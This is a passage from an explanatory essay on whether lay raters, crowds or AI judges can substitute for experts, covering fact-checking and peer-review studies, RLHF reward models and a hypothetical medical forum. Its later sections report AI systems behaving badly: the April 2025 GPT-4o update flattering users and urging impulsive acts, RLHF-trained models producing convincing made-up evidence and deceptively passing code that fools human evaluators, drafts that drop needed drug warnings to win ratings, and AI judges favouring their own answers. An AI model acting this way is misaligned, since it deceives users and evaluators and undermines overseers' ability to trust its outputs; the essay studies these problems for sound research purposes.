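Resnick and colleagues avoided the benchmark problem by testing every panel, lay or expert, on how well its average rating predicted the rating of one journalist who was not on it. A single journalist's ratings predicted another's with a correlation of 0.65, which rose to 0.70 for two journalists and 0.73 for three. The table shows how many lay raters it took to match each of these.

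| What lay raters did | To equal one journalist | To equal two | To equal three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the article | 7.7 | More than 54 | More than 54 |
| Searched for evidence | 3.4 | 7.1 | 15.2 |
| Reviewed links found by others | 3.8 | 13.6 | More than 54 |

The top row fits both earlier studies reasonably well. Eight people who only read the article can replace one journalist, but 54 of them cannot replace two, so their errors were largely shared. Searching removed much of the shared error, presumably because it gave people facts that weren't in the article. It improved the ratings more than choosing better raters did for Allen and colleagues.

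Resnick and colleagues found that raters who reviewed the same few links agreed with one another more than raters who did their own searches. Single ratings from the two groups predicted the journalists' judgments about equally well, but averages of five or more ratings predicted them better when the raters had searched independently. The shared links may have led raters to make the same errors, which averaging would not remove.

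The people who searched may have done better partly because they were more conscientious to begin with. Only 28% of those assigned to search passed the qualifying stage, compared with 41% of those assigned just to read. The experiment also can't show how well searching would work on a story published that morning, when there may be nothing reliable to find.

Liberal raters were much better than conservative ones at predicting the journalists' ratings. Among raters who searched, about two liberals or five to six conservatives equalled one journalist. Either the liberals judged the articles more accurately or they shared a political leaning with the journalists, and Resnick and colleagues say their data can't separate these explanations. All the figures in the table have the same limitation, because they measure how well a crowd predicts a journalist. If journalists make a common mistake, a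 crowd gets credit for making it too.

### Research papers reviewed twice

Allen and colleagues cite a comparison of two established American fact-checking organisations whose ratings correlated at 0.66, and another study in which agreement between well-known organisations was as low as 0.47. Such disagreement is not unusual in other fields. The best measurements of expert disagreement come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that has twice sent a random tenth of its submissions to two separate committees.

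In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) describe the first experiment, which they ran as chairs of the 2014 conference. They randomly split the reviewers into two committees, and both put the same 170 papers through the full review process. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

The results had hardly changed seven years later, after submissions had grown fivefold. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees of 2021 disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35.1% disagreement, which gives a kappa of about 0.34. Again, one committee rejected half of the papers that the other accepted. The 882 include 118 papers that were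 withdrawn by their authors after they saw the reviews. These count as agreement although neither committee reached a decision, and without them the disagreement rate is 26.6%.

The committees agreed least about the best work. One recommended 29 papers for a prominent talk and the other 25, but only three papers were on both lists. They agreed about as little on ethical problems. One flagged 23 papers and the other 22, again with three in common.

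Beygelzimer and colleagues then showed the people in charge of disputed papers what the other committee had written. In 48% of the replies, the respondents considered the paper borderline. In 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% did they think the other committee was right. Some disputes were about how much a contribution mattered. In others, one committee had noticed something the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof.

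Errors and disagreements about importance pose different problems for anyone hoping to replace experts. An incorrect proof is incorrect whatever the committee thinks, and a second committee or a well-equipped crowd might find the error. But more reviewing won't settle how much a contribution matters if competent people weigh it differently. Cortes and Lawrence attributed about half of the variation in reviewers' recommendations to subjective opinion. Even co-authors who had written several papers together disagreed about which paper was better roughly a third of the time.

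Raw agreement can make useless raters look good here, as with the summaries that mostly scored 5 for fluency. The two 2021 committees agreed on 77.0% of papers, but rejecting every paper would have matched a committee on 77.3%. A lay panel that claims to match experts "as well as they match each other" therefore needs to do well on a measure where rejecting everything would score badly, such as kappa or the share of accepted papers on which both panels agree.

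### Criteria that experts can't write down

If experts could explain how they judge, the forum could give its members the explanation and bring their ratings closer to the experts'. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tested something similar with a language model in place of the lay raters. Nine experts scored business proposals on points such as technical soundness and market size, then described the criteria they had used. The researchers adjusted a separate copy of the model to imitate each expert, using the expert's professional background with or without the stated criteria.

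Adding the criteria made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine experts, more accurate for one, and no different for the other. Lin and colleagues suggest that expert judgment is partly tacit, and that the experts may have rationalised their scores when they described them later. The model was a small one from 2024, and the editing technique was designed to insert single facts rather than styles of judgment, so a stronger model or a person might have made better use of the same descriptions. The experts also varied widely in how easy they were to imitate. Before any adjustment, the model's score exactly matched one expert's 34% of the time and another's 2% of the time.

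This is a particular problem for written guidelines. A forum could ask its doctors what makes an answer safe, turn their replies into a checklist, and still get ratings that differ from the doctors' own. Testing the checklist against the 300 answers the doctors have judged would be better than relying on their approval of it.

### Journalists and scientists on climate news

Experts from different professions may disagree more than experts from the same profession. In *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment*, Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked three climate scientists and three experienced journalists to rate the credibility of 50 popular articles on climate and the environment. A crowd of 49 students, mostly from journalism and media schools, and a crowd of 26 freelance workers rated the same articles.

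With 15 raters, the two crowds correlated with the journalists' average at 0.85 and 0.89, but with the scientists' average at only 0.71 and 0.73. Using 25 raters did not raise the correlation with the scientists. The scientists agreed with one another less than the journalists did, which lowers the highest correlation anyone could reach with them, but I estimate from the published figures that this accounts for only about 0.02 of the gap.

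The experts' explanations of their ratings suggest a reason. Scientists wrote mostly about whether the claims were accurate and what evidence the article gave. Journalists put more weight on the publication's reputation. People can recognise a famous newspaper without the training they would need to see that an article has misread a climate model.

The journalists' and scientists' ratings correlated at 0.77, so the crowds agreed with the journalists more closely than the scientists did. Lay raters would have looked very successful if Bhuiyan and colleagues had recruited only journalists as experts, and successful with reservations if they had recruited only scientists. The exact figures are uncertain because the study used three experts from each profession and 50 articles, but the crowds differed from the two professions in the same direction and by similar amounts.

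Neither journalists nor scientists are the right standard for everything. Bhuiyan and colleagues suggest that journalists' criteria may suit a report of a press conference, and scientists' criteria a report of a new finding. A similar choice arises for the medical forum. A pharmacist might judge better than a family doctor whether two medicines interact, while the family doctor might judge better whether a patient needs to be seen today.

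### Three roles for a rater

Which standard to use depends on the raters' role. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for the people whose ratings developers use to train language models, but the distinction applies to any rating scheme.

In the first role, which Coyne calls extension, raters apply someone else's judgment to cases that person has no time for. OpenAI's researchers gave their raters this role when they described an early model as aligned to their own preferences. In the second, raters provide evidence about something that doesn't depend on the person who hired them, either a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or a community's views, such as whether its members find a word offensive. In the third, raters have authority. Their decision counts because of who they are, as a jury's or legislature's does, and it binds the organiser even if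 the organiser disagrees.

| Role | Who should rate | If the organiser's experts disagree with the raters | What replacing the experts requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who can reproduce the experts' verdicts | The experts' verdict stands | Predicting those experts closely enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Both verdicts are evidence | Being at least as accurate about the fact |
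| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | The experts are probably wrong about the community | Reflecting the community accurately |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | The raters' decision stands, within reason | Having the standing to decide |

Under extension, it doesn't matter whether an expert disagrees with other experts. If the forum wants members to apply its head doctor's policy, that doctor's verdicts are correct by definition, and only the doctor's inconsistency limits how well anyone can predict them. A social network that has adopted a panel of fact-checkers as its standard is in the same position. For a crowd meant to do the work of one more panel member, 0.72 is then the right benchmark.

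If crowd ratings are evidence about a fact, so are expert ratings, and there is usually no reason to choose between them. In Allen and colleagues' results, one fact-checker's ratings correlate with another's at 0.62, and the crowd's ratings correlate with any single fact-checker's at about 0.57. The best weighted combination of one fact-checker and the crowd should therefore correlate with another fact-checker's ratings at about 0.67, compared with 0.69 for two fact-checkers combined. So even if the crowd falls slightly short of replacing a fact-checker, adding it to one can help nearly as much as adding a second fact-checker, and it costs about two dollars an article.

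Coyne considers agreement among raters a suitable check on evidence about facts, but it is a weak check because raters can make the same mistakes. Cases that are settled later provide a better one. After a year, the forum could return to answers on which doctors and members disagreed and see which side the official guidance supports by then.

Authority needs a different kind of argument. Suppose the forum must decide whether to allow frank discussion of recreational drugs. Doctors can explain the health risks, but that doesn't entitle them to decide how members should talk to one another. The low correlation between the members' ratings and the doctors' would not be an objection to letting the members decide this. Coyne adds that a handful of volunteers would have no such authority either. That authority has to come from a fair selection process and the organiser's agreement to be bound by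 the outcome.

Many schemes mix these roles in ways that undermine them. If the forum recruits a representative panel and then removes everyone who disagrees with the doctors, the panel no longer represents the members. If the forum also announces that "the community decided", it shifts responsibility to people who were not free to disagree.

Meta announced a change of this kind in January 2025, when it said that user-written Community Notes would replace its professional fact-checking programme. One argument for such a change is accuracy, and the studies above give it limited support. Another is trust, and Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which half of Americans, and 70% of Republicans, thought fact-checkers were biased. A panel of users may have a better claim than a few professionals to decide whether a network should hide a misleading post, label it or leave it alone. But that doesn't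 make users any more accurate at judging whether the post is false, which is a question of evidence.

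## What happens when AI systems are trained on ratings or do the rating

In most of the comparisons so far, people had finished the items before anyone rated them. Training an AI system on ratings changes the items themselves, because the system learns to write whatever raters score highly, and this can make lay ratings less accurate. Developers also increasingly use AI systems to do the rating, which may make lay raters unnecessary.

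### How preferences train a reward model

Suppose the medical forum wants an AI system to draft answers that its members will like. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes, the developers first train a language model to imitate good answers. The model then writes two answers to each question, and members choose the one they prefer.

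Training involves far more answers than members could read, so the developers fit a second model, called the reward model, to predict the members' choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the difference between two scores predicts how often members will choose one answer over the other. The formula is the one given earlier for raters of different reliability, with β set to 1 for everyone. An answer that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. Adding ten points to every score would predict the same choices, so the reward model can rank two answers without showing whether either is safe.

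In the last step, the developers adjust the language model to maximise

average score of its answers − τ × (distance from the original model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed. A larger τ keeps the model closer to the version that imitated good answers. Developers include this penalty because a language model that moves too far from that version to get higher scores may exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

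The members' choices may not be stable preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer questions on which they have no settled view. When they dropped the least consistent raters from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed on 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Dropping raters at random would also reverse some close votes, but they found that the inconsistency shifted ratings in a particular direction. A reward model would learn that shift as if it were a preference.

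### Why selecting for high ratings finds blind spots

Suppose 5% of the model's drafts leave out a drug warning the patient needs. Members don't notice the omission but like the shorter text, so these drafts score one standard deviation higher on average than the others. Members' ratings might still track the doctors' verdicts well across all drafts, because 95% of the drafts don't have this flaw. But the flaw is much more common among the highest-rated drafts. The table assumes that scores for drafts with and without the flaw follow bell curves with the same spread.

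| Drafts the forum keeps | Share that leave out the warning |
|---|---|
| All | 5% |
| Best-rated 1 in 10 | 18% |
| Best-rated 1 in 100 | 36% |
| Best-rated 1 in 1,000 | 54% |
| Best-rated 1 in 10,000 | 69% |

Collecting more ratings per draft would make the problem worse, because it would reduce random variation in the scores and make the flawed drafts' advantage clearer.

Training has a similar effect, even though nobody discards any drafts. In the exact solution to the training objective, each answer's new probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(r/τ). If drafts without the warning score δ points higher and have the same spread of scores as the others, training multiplies the odds of leaving out the warning by e^(δ/τ). With δ = 1, the share of drafts without the warning rises from 5% to 13% at τ = 1, 28% at τ = 0.5 and 74% at τ = 0.25. A larger τ limits the damage,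 but it also limits real improvements, because a point for accuracy counts the same as a point for brevity.

The doctors' 300 verdicts would not reveal this problem if they covered only answers written before the training, so the forum would need its doctors to judge a new random sample of answers after each round.

Raters' preference for agreement can have the same effect as their preference for short answers. AI researchers call a model sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them when it shouldn't. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that raters often prefer sycophantic answers to correct ones. It argues that no amount of preference data can solve this, because a choice between two answers doesn't show whether the chosen answer was better or just more agreeable. That claim seems too strong, since a rater who has seen evidence that the user is wrong can choose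 the answer that corrects the user.

According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), the evidence that RLHF increases sycophancy is mostly observational, so it is often unclear whether the reward model or the training algorithm is responsible. The paper proposes a correction that stops agreement from increasing during training and otherwise keeps the model as close as possible to the normally trained version. Such a correction can only address a flaw that someone has already noticed.

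### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Expert testers had doubts about an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, but users liked it. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

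Before OpenAI released the update, its automatic tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who were experienced model designers familiar with OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The company released the update because of the users' response, began withdrawing it on 28 April, and later called the decision to release it "the wrong call".

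The trial with users was a poor check on the training because both relied on the same kind of feedback. The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. If users rewarded flattery in training, they were likely to reward it again in the trial. The experts' doubts were vague, but they were a more independent check because the model had not been trained to please those experts.

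This account can't show how much of the problem came from user feedback, since several changes went into the same update and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That is a different problem from a lack of expertise. Someone may enjoy a reply that encourages them to quit their job, then regret quitting a month later, but an immediate rating records only the enjoyment. OpenAI promised to block future releases based on qualitative evidence, even when tests with users looked good.

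### Human evaluators misled after training

An earlier experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers harder to spot. People checked work that small language models produced before and after RLHF. In one task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote short programs.

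For the story questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. They rewarded each program for passing its two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people relied on a few simple tests.

Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering then judged the story answers, with the story in front of them and three minutes per answer. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run it. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs.

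| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after the models were trained, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they were not being lazy. The trained models produced more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could still pass every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3% but was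 easier to recognise as wrong.

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later found serious problems in the experiment's code, which they describe in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training software had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question, and the reward models never saw the stories. Under those conditions, the language model had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

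Fluri, Chandna and Carroll repeated the training with the general reward model, using full stories, a newer language model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original training it had fallen as reward rose. When they cut the stories short again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy still did not fall as reward rose. The original fall in accuracy therefore depended on more than the missing text. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators.

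The figures in the table are therefore weak evidence about normal RLHF, in which the reward model is given the material it is judging. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and point out that this has happened in released products. The flawed experiment also resembles some real rating tasks. Forum members who judge a diagnosis without the patient's test results lack key information, much like a reward model that wasn't given the story, so training on their ratings would reward answers for sounding right.

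### Two votes out of 57,477

Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking of language models based on its users' votes. The ranking uses the same formula as the reward model, but scores each language model instead of each answer. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a historical collection from the time of GPT-4, removing two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) changed the leader. On MT-bench, which has 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators, it took 92 of 3,355 votes (2.74%).

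Two votes can matter this much because surprising results have the most influence. When a statistical model fits the scores, each result counts as 1 for a win or 0 for a loss, and it pulls a competitor's score by the difference between that number and the competitor's predicted chance of winning. If a strong model has a 95% chance of beating a weak one, a win pulls its score up by 0.05 and a loss pulls it down by 0.95, so one loss cancels 19 wins. Both votes were losses by one of the two leading models, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The two leaders' scores were so close that removing these losses reversed their order.

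The expert annotators may not be the main reason MT-bench was more stable than Chatbot Arena. When AI judges replaced the human raters, changing the leader took 0.018% of the votes on Chatbot Arena and 1.67% on MT-bench, so most of the difference remained. MT-bench also compared only six models, on questions designed to separate them.

A ranking can be fragile even when every result is correct. Huang, Shen and colleagues also ranked basketball teams by 109,892 NBA results, and removing 17 of them (0.016%) changed the top team. Their method finds the most influential votes to remove, so removing two at random would almost never change the leader.

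A stable ranking does not show that the voters are right. If most voters prefer flattering answers, more votes will make the flattering model's lead harder to overturn. More votes or wider margins of error can address a ranking's fragility, but only an outside standard, such as expert verdicts, can show whether voters are rewarding the wrong thing. A fragile ranking is also easier to manipulate. Huang, Shen and colleagues cite research showing that a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top of the Chatbot Arena ranking.

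### AI judges compared with crowd workers

Lay raters became popular because they were much cheaper than experts, but AI judges are now also cheap. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared the two on yes/no questions from 14 political science studies, such as whether a text discussed taxes or used moral language. The three researchers, all PhD students, labelled 100 texts from each study, as did 13 language models. The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers, who each labelled 20 texts from one study.

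The agreement figures here are values of Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two raters. On the seven studies where the students agreed with one another most, their agreement averaged 0.61, and 12 of the 13 models' agreement with them ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven, the students' agreement was 0.28, and the same 12 models' agreement with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. In both groups of studies, crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models did.

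Nakamura and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement came from the texts and instructions rather than the raters. On the more consistent studies, the models' agreement with one student averaged about 89% when the other two students agreed with each other, and about 66% when they didn't. For one study, the researchers rewrote the instructions to define the terms more clearly and cover mixed cases, and the students' agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most recent models also improved, but two weaker ones did worse with the longer instructions.

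This comparison is better evidence about single crowd workers than about crowds. About 11 people labelled each study's texts, and a majority vote among them should be more accurate than one person's label. Half of the texts the workers saw were also those on which the models disagreed most. The expert standard was modest too, since the students had no training in the individual studies. Nakamura and colleagues checked some of the students' labels against those of the original researchers and outside specialists, and found no sign that the researchers and specialists disagreed with the students more than the students disagreed with one another.

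The contrast is starker for the news summaries that Narayanan reanalysed. The average scores of five crowdworkers correlated with the experts' scores at no more than 0.07. For the same summaries, Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, reports a rank correlation of 0.54 between the average scores of five AI judges and the experts' scores. The summaries and their scores have been public since 2021, so some of the models may have been trained on them, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

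AI judges have also come close to doctors on a task like the forum's. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten doctors judge AI-written answers to 3,800 medical questions. The best of nine AI judges agreed with the doctors' consensus almost as well as a doctor did (a kappa of 0.694 compared with 0.709). The doctors could see a reference answer to each question, which makes judging easier than on a forum without reference answers.

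Four of the five AI judges tested on their own answers rated them more favourably than judges from other model families did. If the forum used one model both to write answers and to approve them, flawed answers could more easily get through. Doctors declined to judge more often as questions got harder, but seven of the nine AI judges declined in at most 0.51% of cases. Philipp and colleagues therefore recommend that doctors continue to check the results. A forum can't rely on such a judge to identify the uncertain answers that its doctors should review.

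### Agreement among AI judges

AI judges often agree with one another for reasons that have little to do with being right. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) examines whether later research had answered a set of astronomy questions. Raters read each of 90 questions alongside summaries of later papers, then labelled it answered, partly addressed, raised by others but still open, or not addressed. The two human raters were Mao, who was not an expert in the field, and a professional annotation team.

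The two human raters, Mao and the professional team, agreed very little, with a kappa of 0.17. Five AI judges agreed with the professional team at least as well as Mao did, with kappas between 0.17 and 0.26. But the two most advanced models, which came from different companies, agreed with each other at 0.60. Testing one of these models against the other would have made it seem far more reliable than comparing it with people did.

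Mao attributes the low agreement between people mainly to the labels, because even careful raters could reasonably disagree about how much evidence counts as an answer. The low agreement therefore doesn't show that the models were wrong. The models may have agreed because they interpreted the labels in the same way, which would make their judgments consistent but not more valid.

Mao also gave the main AI judge evidence that belonged to other questions. The judge said later research had addressed 74% of the questions when it had the right evidence, and 20% when it had the wrong evidence. Its answers therefore depended on the evidence, but its standard was too low. The forum could test both AI judges and members this way, by pairing some answers with the wrong questions and seeing who approves them. Such a test costs little and needs no expert verdicts.

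Ahn's AGORA tries to get more out of several AI judges by estimating how reliable each one is without human labels. It treats a judge's score on an item as a noisy sign of the item's true quality θ:

probability that judge i gives a score of at least k = 1 / (1 + e^(−(αᵢθ − βᵢₖ)))

The number αᵢ is the judge's reliability, which measures how sharply their scores rise with quality. When it is near zero, the scores hardly depend on quality. The numbers βᵢₖ measure how harsh or lenient the judge is. Like Dawid-Skene, the method alternates between estimating the items' quality and the judges' parameters. A judge's weight is roughly proportional to αᵢ², so a judge with half the reliability has about a quarter of the weight. On a five-point scale, the method needs fewer items than Dawid-Skene because it estimates five numbers per judge instead of 20.

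The gains over a plain average were consistent but small. With five AI judges and 50 news summaries, the correlation with the experts was 0.545, compared with 0.518 for the plain average and 0.514 for Dawid-Skene. With all 1,600 summaries, it was 0.568, compared with 0.543 for the plain average. On a large collection of translations, the improvement was only from 0.434 to 0.439. Dropping the judge that agreed least with the others gave a correlation of 0.538 on the 50 summaries, about three quarters of the gain.

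Like Dawid-Skene, the method can't remove errors that all the judges share. Ahn says it should not replace human evaluation where the stakes are high.

Lay raters may be useful even if AI judges are more accurate. Suppose a panel of AI judges has a mean squared error of 1, nearly all of it shared, so adding more AI judges would barely help. A crowd's average has a mean squared error of 2, but its errors are unrelated to the panel's. Giving the crowd a third of the weight reduces the combined error to 0.67. The benefit shrinks if the crowd and the AI judges make the same mistakes, which is likely where developers trained the judges on lay preferences. Both might then give a high rating to a fluent answer that omits a drug warning.

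### Crowd workers who use AI, and AI that helps them judge

A crowd adds independent judgments only if its members don't all ask an AI system for the answer. Nakamura and colleagues disabled copying and pasting for their crowd workers and used several checks for bots. These steps make it harder to use AI but can't rule it out, since a worker can photograph the screen.

Suppose 25 forum members rate each answer, and m of them secretly submit the same AI system's rating. If the AI system's errors are as large as a member's and everyone else errs independently, the variance of the average rating's error is (m² + 25 − m)/625 times that of a single rating. The crowd's average is then as precise as that of 625/(m² + 25 − m) independent raters.

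| Members who copy the AI rating | Equivalent number of independent raters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25 |
| 5 | 13.9 |
| 10 | 5.4 |
| 15 | 2.7 |

Copying an AI system can make the crowd's average less accurate even if the system is more accurate than the members. If ten members copy a system whose mean squared error is a quarter of theirs, the crowd's average is only as accurate as that of about 16 independent raters of the original quality, compared with 25 if nobody had copied. The system's mean squared error would have to be a tenth of theirs for the average to be as accurate as it would be without copying. Reliability weighting without gold items could reduce accuracy further, as it did when Ben and Carl relied on the same cue.

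If the forum wants the AI system's opinion, it should ask openly and count the answer as one rater's. It could also run common AI systems on its gold items and look for members who repeat the systems' mistakes. Matching correct answers would prove little, since good raters will often agree.

AI systems can also help members judge for themselves. Wen and colleagues list several ways, including breaking a task into smaller parts, writing tests for a program, pointing out possible errors and having two AI systems debate the answer. When they wrote in 2024, most researchers had not tested these methods on subtle errors that mislead people. Success with ordinary errors is weak evidence that a method will work on answers a system has learned to make convincing.

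Help is most likely to work when it gives raters evidence that they lack and can check, as searching did in the fact-checking study by Resnick and colleagues. An AI system could reduce the work of searching by finding the official interaction list for each drug mentioned in an answer. But if it shows every rater the same misleading source, they may all make the same mistake.

Nakamura and colleagues also suggest using AI systems to improve the instructions. Several models label the same texts, and people review the texts that the models label differently to see whether a rule is unclear. The forum could do this before asking members to rate anything, but the method would miss rules that all the models misapply in the same way.

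The forum could test whether an AI assistant improves members' judgment by giving it to a randomly chosen half of them and comparing both halves' ratings with the doctors' verdicts. The test answers should include some from the AI system the forum trained on members' ratings. If members with the assistant approve fewer dangerous answers without rejecting more sound ones, the assistant is helping. If they only agree with one another more, they may just be repeating its assessments.
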